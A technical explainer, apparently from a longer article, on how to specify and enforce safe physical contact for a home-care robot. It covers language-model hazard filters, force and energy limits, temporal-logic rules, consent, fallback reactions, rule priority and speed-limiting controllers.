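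The filter did learn to distinguish between objects. In a separate block-task test, the robot touched an object 26% of the time when the constraint named it and 74% of the time when it did not. Most of that difference disappeared with objects the filter had not been trained on, where the figures were 52% and 60%. The second result is more relevant to homes, which contain many objects that no developer trained on.

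Training such a filter also requires a way to detect failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models on this task, using 500 images. The best, Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56.4% of the failures and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe images, so the researchers used measured distances instead.

### What to avoid, but not how hard to press

For "avoid the milk box", the failure rule in Tabbara and colleagues' filter is

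h = d_min − d_thresh

where d_min is the smallest distance between the robot, including anything it holds, and the named object. The robot fails when h drops below zero. The words determine which object the rule applies to, but the rule itself is the same kind of minimum distance that makes blanket avoidance unsuitable for care. The other two filters have a little more variety.

| Filter | What the language model or instruction determines | What the robot enforces |
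|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Which objects to avoid, in which direction and with how much care | Forbidden zones, approach speed and a penalty for tilting |
| Feng and colleagues | Which objects to avoid or slow down near | Buffer distances and speed caps |
| Tabbara and colleagues | Which object to avoid or which block to pick up | A minimum distance from an obstacle, or a maximum distance from the right block |

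None of them limits force. If the woman asks the robot to wash her arm but be gentle with the bruise, the closest available rules are to avoid the bruise or move slowly near it. Neither limits how hard the sponge may press. Feng and colleagues mention force limits as a next step for robots that handle objects. A language model could reasonably identify the bruise and choose the kind of contact, but the force limit should come from injury data, since none of these studies tested whether a model can estimate a safe force.

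A minimum distance is still the right kind of limit for many semantic hazards, such as tea near a laptop. It can even cover the medicine if the robot keeps the pill half a metre from everyone except the woman. The hard part is then recognising her, and changing the distance won't help if the robot mistakes her sister for her. Scanning the packet and checking it against a prescription list would at least confirm the drug and the dose without relying on a language model.

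### Whether such judgements can carry a guarantee

The main objection to all of this is that a language model's answers are probabilistic. If a robot meets ten semantic hazards a day, a model that catches 99% of them will miss about one every ten days. The safety functions that ISO expects in industrial robots fail dangerously about once in 260 years of continuous running. Taking the majority of repeated answers, as Brunke and colleagues do, helps only when the errors are independent. If the camera software has mislabelled the cup, every answer is based on the same mistake. Jindal and colleagues describe closing the gaps in their results as a step towards meeting functional safety standards.

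*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) sharpens the objection by arguing that a model that cannot consistently respect a numerical distance cannot be trusted with vaguer goals. It accepts that such goals, for example not handing over a tool blade first, are hard to program as fixed rules and are a real reason to involve language models. Its argument is only partly convincing, because ordinary software can enforce the distance, and a model that is unreliable with numbers may still be good at recognising knives. But ignoring a clear instruction during a long session is still worrying, because it suggests that the model may ignore other instructions too.

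The usual reply is that a language model may tighten the robot's limits but never loosen them:

permitted movements = movements within the physical limits ∩ movements within the semantic limits

The symbol ∩ means that a movement must satisfy both. Brunke and colleagues add their semantic limits to the collision limits, and Feng and colleagues use whichever safety margin is smaller. If the language model gives a wrong answer, the robot may carry tea over a laptop, but its collision limits still apply. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* similarly describes safety as several imperfect layers, like slices of Swiss cheese.

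This reply is sound for the physical limits, but it does not guarantee protection against the semantic hazards. That may be acceptable for a laptop, but for medicine the robot needs a check that does not depend on the model. Tightening the limits also has drawbacks, including the restrictions on safe tasks and the 6% success rate at wiping, and it can be dangerous. If every surface becomes a forbidden zone while the robot holds a hot pan, it has nowhere to put the pan down.

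Permitted contact raises a harder problem because someone has to choose the default limit that the model tightens. Suppose the robot may touch people by default, and the model withdraws permission when it detects a knife. If the model misses the knife, the robot is still allowed to touch someone with the blade. If the robot must instead keep its distance by default, the model has to grant permission when it detects a sponge. That loosens a limit, which the reply rules out.

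One way around this is to use simpler sensors to permit contact and let the model only block it. The robot could touch the woman only when its gripper is empty or holds a registered soft tool, such as a sponge in a mount with an electronic tag. She would also have to ask for help, perhaps by pressing a button. The model could still block contact, for example if it detected a bruise or a frightened expression. If the rule applied to both hands, a two-armed robot could not steady her while carrying her tea, which may be safer if the tea is hot.

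## Writing permitted contact as a rule that can be checked

Suppose the robot may touch the woman only when its gripper is empty or holds a sponge. The rule must also specify where the robot may touch her, how hard and for how long, precisely enough that software can check compliance while the robot moves and a tester can check it afterwards.

### What the rule has to state

| Part of the rule | Example: steadying her arm | What can happen if the rule omits it |
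|---|---|---|
| People covered | The woman herself | The robot applies her limits to a child |
| Task | Helping her stand up from a chair | It steadies her while carrying hot tea |
| Robot surface or held object | Padded forearm, gripper empty | A bare metal corner presses on her skin |
| Body region | Her forearm | It touches her somewhere unwelcome |
| Purpose | To give her something to lean on | It pulls her to her feet |
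| Load limit over time | One force for a brief knock, a lower one for a hold | It holds her as hard as it may briefly bump her |
| Awareness and agreement | She has seen the arm and asked for help | The touch startles her |
| Fallback | Hold still, then lower her onto the chair | It lets go while she is leaning on it |

Pagliarani and colleagues ask that any safety claim include much of this information, along with the environment and any training or protective equipment it assumes. In their worked example, a humanoid hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Patients, visitors and staff have separate limits, and the robot uses cautious ones when it can't tell which group a person belongs to. An equivalent rule in the kitchen would permit no deliberate contact with anyone the robot does not recognise.

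The task matters because an action that is safe in one phase can be dangerous in the next. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) select safety rules by task when they score simulated robots. For example, they drop the rule against tilting a held object when the robot has to put a bottle in a wine rack. They drop it for the whole episode, though, and acknowledge that this can miss violations in other phases. Permission to touch a person should be narrower. Permission to steady the woman could begin once the robot has put down the tea and end once she is standing securely.

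### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for stating how things change over time. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, as *A Signal Temporal Logic Planner for Ergonomic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) explains. Signal temporal logic applies these words to measured quantities such as force.

Writing a rule in temporal logic exposes gaps that are easy to miss in everyday language. In "Hold the cup until she grasps it", for example, the logical "until" normally also requires that she eventually grasps the cup. The robot can't ensure that, so the rule needs a second ending in which the robot puts the cup on the table.

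A robot can't check the future while it is moving, so its software needs operators that refer to the past. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), a tool for checking simulated robots, uses "historically" for a condition that held at every moment of a past interval and "once" for a condition that held at at least one moment in it.

A checker can also calculate how close the robot came to breaking a rule. Pagliarani and colleagues define a safety margin for force:

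ρ = 1 − F / F_max

The margin is 1 − F/F_max, where F is the contact force and F_max is the limit. It is positive when the force is below the limit, zero at the limit and negative above it. If the limit is 140 N, a force of 35 N gives a margin of 0.75 and a force of 200 N gives −0.43.

The same formula works for pressure. When a contact has to satisfy several limits, the rule's margin is the smallest of the individual margins. Suppose a gripper corner with an area of 0.1 cm² presses on the back of the woman's hand with 30 N. The force margin is 0.79, but the pressure is 300 N/cm² against a limit of 190 N/cm², so the pressure margin and the rule's margin are both −0.58.

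### A two-phase rule for a hand

ISO's limits for the hand are 280 N for a short impact and 140 N for a sustained press. Written as a rule, with 0.5 s as the boundary, they become:

always (F ≤ 280 N and (historically[0, 0.5 s](F > 1 N) → F ≤ 140 N))

The arrow means "if … then". The force may never exceed 280 N, and it may not exceed 140 N once contact has lasted half a second without a break. The 1 N threshold stops sensor noise from counting as contact. A press that stays at 200 N has a margin of 0.29 during the first half-second and −0.43 afterwards.

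Mensah and Kress-Gazit wrote a slightly different version for a simulated robot that had to switch on a stove and put a coffee pot on it:

F < 280 N and once[0, 0.5 s](F < 140 N)

They tested two vision-language-action models, which together completed the task in 99 of 100 attempts. With a single limit of 140 N, 89 of the 99 successful runs broke the rule, always while a robot finger was pressing the stove button. With the two-phase rule, 27 did, 23 of them through sustained presses. These results are limited evidence about injury because the robots were pressing a button rather than a person's hand, but they show that whether a run breaks the rule depends strongly on whether the rule includes time.

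Their version would allow a robot to press at 250 N for 0.4 s, ease off to 130 N for 0.1 s and repeat this indefinitely, because the force would drop below 140 N at some point in every half-second. The version that counts from the start of contact forbids this, but the robot could still strike, lift off and strike again. A complete rule would also require the robot, after any contact above 140 N, to carry out its fallback before touching the person again.

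A monitor that samples too slowly can also miss violations of a well-written rule. In these tests, the monitor took one reading per control step, or about one every 50 ms. The collision model used earlier to set speed limits predicts that the force on a free hand peaks after about 4 ms, so a monitor sampling at that rate could miss the peak.

Other researchers have used similar notations for contact, though not for deliberate touch. SafeVLA-Bench includes contact limits of 200 N in signal temporal logic, but its scenes contain no people. *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) uses a temporal logic called TRIO to look for hazardous contacts in factories. Contact could be hazardous if a person and a robot reach the same point at the same time, but may be negligible if one of them is already there and stays still. The software finds a sequence of events that fits a given description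 or reports that none exists, so an engineer can look for dangerous sequences before anyone builds the workplace.

### Acting when the margin is uncertain

Before a touch, the robot can only predict the force, so Pagliarani and colleagues use a cautious lower estimate of the margin, L_α. The smallest margin during the action should fall below L_α in at most a fraction α of validation trials. The robot may take the action only if L_α is above zero. Otherwise it must choose another action or use its fallback.

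Suppose the limit for supporting the woman's forearm is 25 N and α is 5%. If the robot raises its arm at normal speed, the most likely peak force is 15 N, which gives a margin of 0.4. But 5% of the predicted outcomes exceed 28 N, so L_α is 1 − 28/25 = −0.12 and the robot is not permitted to move this way. If it moves more slowly and only 5% of outcomes exceed 21 N, L_α is 0.16 and the touch is permitted.

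The choice of α deserves as much attention as the limit itself. If the robot steadies her twice a day and every touch barely passes this test, she could feel more than 25 N about once every ten days. That may be tolerable for a comfort limit but not for a limit meant to prevent fractures, so α should be much smaller where the possible injury is worse.

When the estimated margin for the planned action is negative, the margin for a fallback such as backing away may be even worse. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend measuring the lowest margin during recovery and the time the robot takes to return to a positive one. A specification should also require the robot to compare its possible fallbacks before it uses one.

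### Agreement to being touched

*Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia* discusses robots that might use Humanitude, a care technique, and distinguishes acceptable touch from physically safe touch. It draws attention to the moments before contact, which resemble the way people adjust their distance before starting a conversation. Some people will prefer not to be touched at all. Leven and colleagues cite an earlier study of robot guidance in which only one of four older participants chose physical contact.

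A single yes-or-no setting for consent is also a simplification. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019) describes five forms of consent in common law and applies them to robots. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, point out that consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, whereas a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.

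It seems sensible to require both a lasting agreement to touch and a fresh one each time. The woman, or someone entitled to decide for her, agrees in advance to the kinds of help the robot may give. She then agrees to each touch, ideally by doing something the robot can detect. When she wants to stand up, the robot could hold its forearm still beside her and let her put her arm on it. Her movement shows that she has noticed the robot, wants the support and is ready.

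Calinescu and colleagues discuss a home-care robot with a rule to call the emergency services within four minutes if someone is lying on the floor, unless the person does not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so their silence counts as a refusal and the rule forbids the call when they need it most. The corrected rule applies the exception only if the person is responsive, so the robot must also be able to check for a response, for example by asking "Are you okay?"

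Silence should have the opposite effect on touch. If the woman does not answer when the robot offers to wash her arm, the robot should not wash it. The default depends on what would happen if the robot guessed wrong. She may die if it fails to call an ambulance she needs, which is far worse than the nuisance of an unwanted one. Washing her against her wishes would be an intrusion, and the robot can avoid that risk because the wash can wait.

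### The kitchen robot's rules

The table applies these principles to three tasks. It is an illustration, and a developer would have to test every number.

| | Passing a cup | Steadying an arm | Handing over a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | The woman, and adult guests who ask | The woman | The woman, with nobody else in reach |
| Robot surface or object | Gripper and cup | Padded forearm, both grippers empty | Gripper and knife handle |
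| Body region | Hands | Forearm and hand | Hand |
| Purpose | To transfer the cup | To let her lean while she stands up | To transfer the knife |
| Limit for deliberate touch | 10 N | 25 N | 10 N, and no contact with the blade |
| Limit for an accident | 100 N for 0.5 s, then 50 N | 110 N for 0.5 s, then 55 N | As for the cup, and no contact with the blade |
| Agreement | She reaches for the cup | She asks, then puts her arm on the robot's | She asks, looks at the knife and reaches for the handle |
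| Fallback | Put the cup on the table | Hold still, then lower her onto the chair | Hold still and keep hold of the knife, then put it down |

The accident limits are about 35% of ISO's limits, the same fraction that the bathing benchmark applied to pain thresholds. The limits for deliberate touch are much lower. The forearm limit of 25 N is less than a sixth of the 160 N that ISO allows for a sustained press. It is above the median of 14.3 N that older volunteers applied when leaning on a robot, and below the limit of about 35 N that would spare nine women in ten from pain. The hand limit of 10 N is a fourteenth of ISO's limit, because passing something requires only light contact.

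*PrioriTouch* offers a formula for limits of this kind:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × S

S is how often people in the survey of 98 chose that part of the body for practical help, divided by the figure for the most popular part. If the pain limit is 100 N, the comfort limit is 70 N for the most popular part, 35 N for one chosen half as often, and zero for one that nobody chose. The zero is useful because it bans contact with parts that nobody chose. But accepting touch on a part of the body half as often does not mean tolerating half the force there. The factor of 0.7 also looks too generous. On the breastbone, 70% of the 80 N limit that Behrens and colleagues propose is 56 N, which their formula predicts would hurt about 80% of women. S would lower the limit further, but for a reason unrelated to pain.

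The same system lets people adjust the limits in ordinary language, so "my stomach hurts a bit" slightly lowers the limit for the abdomen. In a test, ten of 11 young adults preferred describing how they felt over giving a number in newtons. The woman should be able to lower any limit this way immediately. She might also be allowed to raise one, but only up to a ceiling in the specification, in case the robot mishears her.

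### Fallbacks that cause harm

Stopping is a good fallback for a robot that has not yet touched anyone. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a robot arm suddenly moved towards a resting dancer's legs. About two seconds later, as the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, an operator pressed the emergency button, which cut the power and froze the arm.

If the arm had already been pressing the leg against something solid, freezing would have kept the leg trapped. Škerlj and Haddadin (2026), in *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, warn that manufacturers' safety monitors, which lock the brakes when the arm exceeds a limit, can injure people in this way. Besides a plain stop, they programmed a Franka arm with several other reactions:

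- **Yielding:** the arm moves in the direction in which the person pushes it.
- **Retracting:** the arm moves a few centimetres away from the contact. One version keeps the gripper at the same angle so that it does not tilt what it is holding.
- **Going weightless:** the motors support only the arm's own weight, so the person can push it aside.

If a hand is trapped between the gripper and the worktop, retracting is the best first choice because it does not depend on the woman's strength. If the robot is holding a cup, it should keep the gripper level as it retracts. But if her fingers are around a knife blade, the robot must hold still.

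The right direction for a robot to move after contact depends on whether it has hit a person or clamped them. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) studied a robot that could trap a person between its links. The robot retracted after a collision, and after clamping it also opened the links. In the experiments, contact ended in less than 130 ms. A neural network distinguished clamping from collision with 80% accuracy, so about one contact in five could trigger the wrong reaction. A specification should therefore check what each reaction would do if the robot had misjudged the contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* also considers a robot that traps both hands against a table. To avoid missing this kind of clamping, its method treats body parts that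 could touch each other as one combined part.

Letting go is a harmful fallback when the robot is supporting someone. If a fault occurs while the woman is half-standing, the robot should keep its arm in place, tell her what it is doing and lower her slowly onto the chair. It must be able to do this without its cameras or the language model, because either may have caused the fault.

A humanoid makes this harder. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1 humanoid at Siemens, with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. Established methods could assess the system up to the controller's stop command, but not the robot's response to it. The usual response, cutting the power, would make a walking humanoid fall, and standing still requires the balancing software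 to keep working. They call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Until someone solves it, a base that stays upright without power is the better choice for supporting people.

### A person who leans and a child who comes in

The woman stumbles while standing up and puts 80 N of force on the robot's forearm. The limit for deliberate touch is 25 N, so the margin is −2.2. Software that always enforced the limit would move the arm away, and the woman would fall.

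The rule has to distinguish force that the robot causes by moving from force that the person applies. Above 25 N, the robot must not move towards her, but it may keep its arm still and bear the load. Above 55 N, it starts to lower her onto the chair. The rule allows this load, which may hurt or bruise her arm, because a fall could break her hip.

Some loads are beyond the robot's control. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot can do to remain safe if someone suddenly runs into it. The specification can only require padding and record such an impact as a harm that the robot did not cause by moving.

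Leaning on a robot can also restart it by accident. Škerlj and Haddadin's robot resumes work after a fault when a person pushes it with more than 10 N. This is convenient in a laboratory, but a person resting an arm on the robot would often exceed 10 N. A care robot should require a button press or a spoken command instead.

Suppose her grandson now runs into the kitchen. He has not agreed to be touched, and there are no data for setting his contact limits, so the robot should keep its distance. If it is carrying a cup, it can stop and put the cup down out of his reach. If it is holding a knife, it should stop, warn him and keep the blade pointing away from him, turning the blade only if the space around it is clear. If it is supporting the woman, the rule about the child conflicts with the rule about supporting her, because the robot can't back away without dropping her.

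### Which rule comes first

Engineers can find many such conflicts before they build the robot. Calinescu and colleagues write rules in the form "when … then … unless …", which a computer can check. In their example, one rule requires the robot to call the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another forbids it to call them for a time after a person falls, if that person refuses the call. If the alarm sounds soon after the fall, the robot can't obey both rules. One proposed fix is to shorten the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks for such conflicts and for rules that are redundant, too weak to prevent a known harm, or so strict that they block something the robot has to do.

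Shortening the ban removes the contradiction, but the robot may still wait up to a minute during a fire. Stating which rule has priority is better, and Calinescu and colleagues also suggest letting the smoke alarm override the ban. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) shows how the order of exceptions can express priority. A robot opens the curtains when the user asks. The first exception is that it leaves them closed if the user is undressed, and the second is that it opens them anyway if the user is highly distressed. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the last exception that applies determines what the robot does.

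For the kitchen robot, a reasonable order would be:

1. Prevent serious or irreversible injury to anyone.
2. Respect a refusal.
3. Stay within the limits for pain and minor injury.
4. Finish the task.

The first rule comes before refusal because letting go can itself cause the injury. If the woman says "let go" while half-standing, the robot should lower her onto the chair and then release her, which delays the release by only a few seconds. Refusal comes before minor injury because she is entitled to turn down help and risk a bruise. Someone else may have to decide for a person who can't weigh the risk, but that decision belongs in the agreement made beforehand.

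Under this order, the robot keeps supporting the woman because a fall could injure her seriously, while the boy risks a bruise at most if he bumps into a stationary padded arm. The robot holds still, asks him to step back, and then lowers her onto the chair. If both risked equally serious injuries, one could argue for protecting the boy first, because he gains nothing from the robot's help.

A rule should count as threatened only when its cautious margin L_α is negative. Otherwise, a strict order of rules could stop the robot from acting, because almost any movement carries some tiny chance of serious injury and the first rule might always override the others. If every available action threatens the first rule, the robot should choose the one likely to cause the least severe injury. It should not simply compare margins, because a margin of −0.5 for a fingertip's force limit and −0.5 for a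 blade's distance limit do not represent equal harm. Fan and colleagues give a similar warning about their severity scores.

The order of the first three rules should also stay fixed while the robot learns. *PrioriTouch* learns from feedback which contacts to relieve first when the robot's arm touches several parts of the body at once. Relieving one contact can increase the force on another, so the system tries a new order in simulation before using it on the person. This is a good way to decide whether to relieve pressure on her shoulder or her stomach first, as long as both contacts stay within the limits that prevent injury.

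## Keeping within the limits while the robot moves

A rule may limit the force on the woman's hand to 50 N, but until the gripper touches her, the robot can control only its speed and energy. The table shows what can still help at each stage of a contact. It uses the arm from the earlier speed calculations, which has an effective mass of 8 kg and brakes that slow it by 3.3 m/s every second.

| Stage | What can still reduce the harm | Time available |
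|---|---|---|
| Before contact | Slowing down or changing course | 0.3 s to stop from 1 m/s |
| Impact | Only the speed, mass and padding that the arm arrives with | 4 ms until the force on a free hand peaks, 16 ms for a trapped hand |
| Sustained contact | Yielding, or limiting how hard the motors push | 0.5 s until the lower force limit applies |
| Afterwards | Releasing the person and deciding whether to resume | Seconds |

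### Looking up a safe speed

In *On Making Robots Understand Safety*, Haddadin, Haddadin, Khoury and colleagues (2012) proposed a speed limiter that became known as the Safe Motion Unit. It looks up the speed in injury data and does not use the force limit or tissue stiffness value that the speed formula in the 2016 specification starts from.

Researchers run impact tests with different masses, speeds and shapes, and record the injuries. For each shape and body part, they draw a "safety curve" showing the highest speed at which each mass keeps injury below a chosen level. As the robot moves, its software calculates the effective mass at each point that might hit someone, picks the curve for the shape at that point and reads off the maximum speed. If the planned movement is faster, the robot slows down.

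*Method for controlling a robot device, robot device and computer program product*, a patent for a similar method, gives the curve as a straight line:

v_max = c₁m + c₂, but never less than v₁ or more than v₂

Here m is the effective mass, and c₁ and c₂ depend on the shape. With made-up values of −0.1 m/s per kilogram for c₁ and 1.1 m/s for c₂, a 3 kg arm could move at 0.8 m/s and an 8 kg arm at 0.3 m/s. For a very heavy arm, the formula may give a speed below the lower bound v₁, and the robot could then move faster than the data support, so v₁ needs its own evidence.

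Kirschner and colleagues followed this procedure in the screwdriver tests on pig claws. They used their own injury data to choose a speed at which they expected nothing worse than a dent in the skin.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, object that the lookup assumes a stationary person and a known direction of contact. The direction matters because the effective mass depends on it, and a robot can rarely predict the angle at which an elbow will meet its gripper. Other researchers have used the average effective mass over all directions, but the average gives no guarantee for the worst direction.

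### Slowing down so as not to startle anyone

A movement that could not injure the woman may still make her jump, and she could then spill her tea or knock her hand against the robot. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) add a second speed limit to prevent this.

The researchers asked 29 people to answer a quiz on a tablet while a Franka arm moved at a distance of about 44 cm. Occasionally, the arm came straight towards them and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet, at 0.25 m/s in one series and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in the other. Two people then watched the videos for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, twitches and freezing. The first approach startled people much more than later ones, so the researchers left it out of their model. The model therefore describes people who already expect the robot to move, and a visitor may not expect this.

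From the results, the researchers drew a line intended to keep the chance of a startle at 15%. The speeds they report fit

v_EMU = 0.03 + 1.5d

with the distance d in metres and the speed in metres per second. Within 30 cm of a person, the robot uses the lowest of three speeds:

v = min(v_task, v_SMU, v_EMU)

Here v_task is the speed the task calls for and v_SMU is the limit from the Safe Motion Unit. The startle limit applies only within 30 cm. Suppose the task calls for 0.6 m/s and the injury limit is 0.18 m/s because the worktop might trap the woman's hand. At 20 cm, the startle limit is 0.33 m/s, so the injury limit sets the speed. Closer than 10 cm, the startle limit is the lower of the two, and at 5 cm it is about 0.1 m/s. Under the startle limit alone, the approach from 30 cm takes about 1.8 s, which is acceptable in a kitchen.

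In a test with 11 more people, at most 13% of approaches startled anyone when the robot stopped 10 cm or more away. At 5 cm, 14% or 19% did, depending on who judged the video. At the closest stop, about 4 cm from the fingertips, 25 to 50% did, although the arm was moving at only 0.03 m/s. The numbers are small, but they suggest that very close approaches startle people even when the robot is slow. Every deliberate touch involves closing that distance, so it would help if the robot held still and let the woman make the last movement herself, as in the earlier rule for steadying her arm.

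### A filter that brakes in time

Both of those methods say how fast the robot may move now, but neither checks that it can slow down before it reaches a place with a lower limit. A control barrier function, the kind of limit that kept the cup of water out of the space above the laptop, can do this too. The number h, which must not fall below zero, now depends on the robot's speed as well as its position. The safety filter allows only commands that satisfy

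dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that determines how early the filter acts. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts within its limits and always satisfies the inequality therefore stays within them. Zanella and colleagues report that researchers mostly use such filters near people to enforce a speed limit, though some limit the robot's energy directly.

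Suppose the gripper is moving in a straight line towards a worktop where the woman has put her hand. It may arrive at no more than v_c = 0.18 m/s. If d is the remaining distance, v the speed and b the braking rate of 3.3 m/s², a suitable function is

h = v_c² + 2bd − v²

At the moment of contact d is zero, so keeping h at or above zero means that v is at most v_c. If u is the commanded acceleration towards the hand, then dh/dt = −2v(b + u), and the inequality becomes

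u ≤ γh/(2v) − b

With γ = 5 per second and the gripper moving at 0.6 m/s, the filter would act as follows.

| Distance to the hand | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 1.65 | Speeding up by at most 3.6 m/s² |
| 10 cm | 0.33 | Only braking, by at least 1.9 m/s² |
| 5 cm | 0 | Only braking at the full 3.3 m/s² |

If a learned model asks the arm to speed up at 10 cm, the filter makes it brake instead.

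The guarantee holds only if the arm can brake as hard as the filter assumes. At 10 cm, the filter allows speeds up to 0.83 m/s, because the arm can still slow to 0.18 m/s in time. If the arm is carrying a full pan that halves its braking rate, it will arrive at 0.60 m/s, and the collision model predicts about 470 N on the trapped hand instead of 140 N. The software therefore has to update the braking rate, b, whenever the robot picks something up. Pagliarani and colleagues list the general conditions: an accurate model, a clear view of the situation, enough computing speed, and motors strong enough to make the correction.

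### Checking every contact that could happen

The worked example assumed that the software knew where the hand was going to be. Thumm and colleagues' method, called SARA shield, assumes only that no part of a person moves faster than 1.6 m/s. About 167 times a second, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the next short piece of the planned movement and adds a braking movement that ends in a complete stop.
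2. It calculates all the space that each part of the robot could occupy during that time, and all the space that each part of the person could reach.
3. Where the two overlap, contact is possible, and it checks whether the robot could clamp the body part against a fixed object or between two of its own links.
4. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, that shape and that kind of contact.
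5. If the robot passes everywhere, it carries out the planned piece. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking movement that passed.

Since every approved plan ends with an approved stop, the robot always has one ready.

The third step would find possible clamping almost everywhere on a crowded table, so the method rules out clamping where the gap is wider than the body part or where every point on the link is moving away from the surface behind the person. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because one end of a turning link can move away while the other closes in.

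The table gives the energy limits for the hand. The limits for blunt contact come from ISO. Those for metal shapes come from the pig-claw and pig-foot tests, with the free-hand ones taken from Kirschner and colleagues.

| Shape on the robot | Hand free | Hand clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.49 J |
| Wedge | 2.0 J | 0.05 J |
| Sheet | 0.9 J | 0.11 J |
| Corner | 0.375 J | 0.02 J |

If the 8 kg arm has an exposed corner, it could move at about 0.31 m/s near a hand that is free to move, but at only 0.07 m/s where it might clamp a hand.

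The table allows the robot to hit a free hand with four times as much energy when its gripper has a metal wedge as when it has a blunt pad. This is because ISO's blunt limits are meant to prevent pain, while the wedge limit is meant to prevent only broken skin. A specification that promises to avoid pain should cap the limits for metal shapes at the blunt value.

#### How much work the robot gets done

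Thumm and colleagues compared SARA shield with other methods by first recording six people doing five table-top tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far along its path the robot would have moved under each method during those recordings, relative to a robot that ignored people.

| Method | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
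| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment before contact becomes possible | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Safe Motion Unit, with clamping limits everywhere | 83.4% |
| SARA shield, with clamping limits everywhere | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

These figures are for a blunt gripper, but SARA shield did almost as well with sharp ones (92.5%). On a real Schunk arm, using the limits for a corner, the robot completed 93.7% of its path, compared with 55.9% for the method that stops at the last moment. Permitting slow contact let the robot do about two-thirds more work in the same time than the best method that avoids contact.

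The benefit of distinguishing free contact from clamping is less certain. The distinction added about ten percentage points even for the blunt gripper, although the published limits for blunt contact are the same in both cases. The article doesn't explain this gain. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with stopping.

#### Whether the contacts stayed within the limits

For clamped contact, the researchers drove the arm into a force-measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They made five measurements for each of four shapes and five body parts, and none exceeded its limit. However, they entered the position of the "person" by hand, so the tests checked the robot's control of its energy but not its ability to find people.

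For free contact, the arm hit a pendulum weighing 1.1 to 6.1 kg, and the pendulum never swung away with more energy than the limit allowed. The arm could still have exceeded the limit, because a pendulum takes up all of the arm's energy only if its mass matches the arm's effective mass, here 4.3 kg, and no energy is lost in the collision. Thumm and colleagues suspect that some was lost at higher speeds.

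The most doubtful assumption for a home is that people will not hurt themselves by moving into the robot. SARA shield allows for people moving at up to 1.6 m/s when calculating whether contact is possible, but it counts only the robot's own energy when calculating how severe the contact would be. If the woman reaches at 1 m/s towards a gripper that approaches at 0.35 m/s, her hand absorbs about 15 times as much energy as it would if she kept still. A cautious designer could reduce the limits to allow for a normal reach, but would lose some of the gain shown in the table.

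### Detecting the contact and responding to it

Thumm and colleagues' robot took up to 100 ms to react to a contact, about as long as other recent methods take. That is too late to reduce the first peak in force, but it leaves 0.4 s to lower the force before the limit for a sustained press applies.

Many arms detect contact through their own motors. The controller calculates the torque each joint should need for the current movement and compares it with the measured torque or motor current. It treats a difference above a set threshold as contact. A low threshold detects contact sooner but causes false alarms, for example when the robot picks up a heavier cup than expected.

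Collisions are harder to detect when the robot is supporting someone. While the woman leans on the forearm with 15 N, the detector must not treat her weight as a collision. If the designer only raises the threshold, the robot may miss her other hand caught behind its elbow, so it must locate each force on its body. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (Kim, 2017) shows that fairly simple sensors on some robots can determine the location, direction and size of an outside force anywhere on the body. The dissertation also combines contact sensors with laser scanning to distinguish simultaneous contacts.

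The base of a mobile robot needs similar protection, because it can hit someone's legs even when the arm stays within its limits. Kim's test robot was a 40 kg wheeled base that could move in any direction. In one set of experiments, it detected contact with a wall when its deviation from the planned path exceeded its usual error. It then estimated the wall's direction from its recent positions, stopped pushing that way and slid along the surface, helped by rollers on its sides. This works well for getting past a cupboard but would be less suitable for a person's shins, partly because the robot has to push until the error builds up and partly because sliding can damage fragile skin. After touching a person, the base should back off unless that would trap someone else.

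### Energy budgets

An energy tank is a running account of how much energy the controller may still put into the robot. At each control step, which lasts Δt, the software subtracts the energy it has just delivered:

E_new = E_old − FvΔt

F is the force the controller applies and v is the speed in the same direction. When the account reaches zero, the controller can no longer add energy. Zanella and colleagues explain that the starting balance therefore caps the energy the arm can carry into a collision, provided nothing refills the account.

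A hand trapped against the worktop can store 140²/(2 × 75,000) = 0.13 J in its tissue before the force reaches ISO's limit. An 8 kg arm that starts from rest and receives only this much energy can reach at most 0.18 m/s, the same limit that the speed formula gives.

However, arms also use energy for other things. If joint friction resists the movement with 5 N at the gripper, a budget of 0.13 J runs out after 2.6 cm. A useful tank has to separate such losses from energy that could reach a person, and also count the energy that a person adds by pushing the arm. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework*, which Zanella and colleagues discuss, does both and can change the budget according to which body part is nearest.

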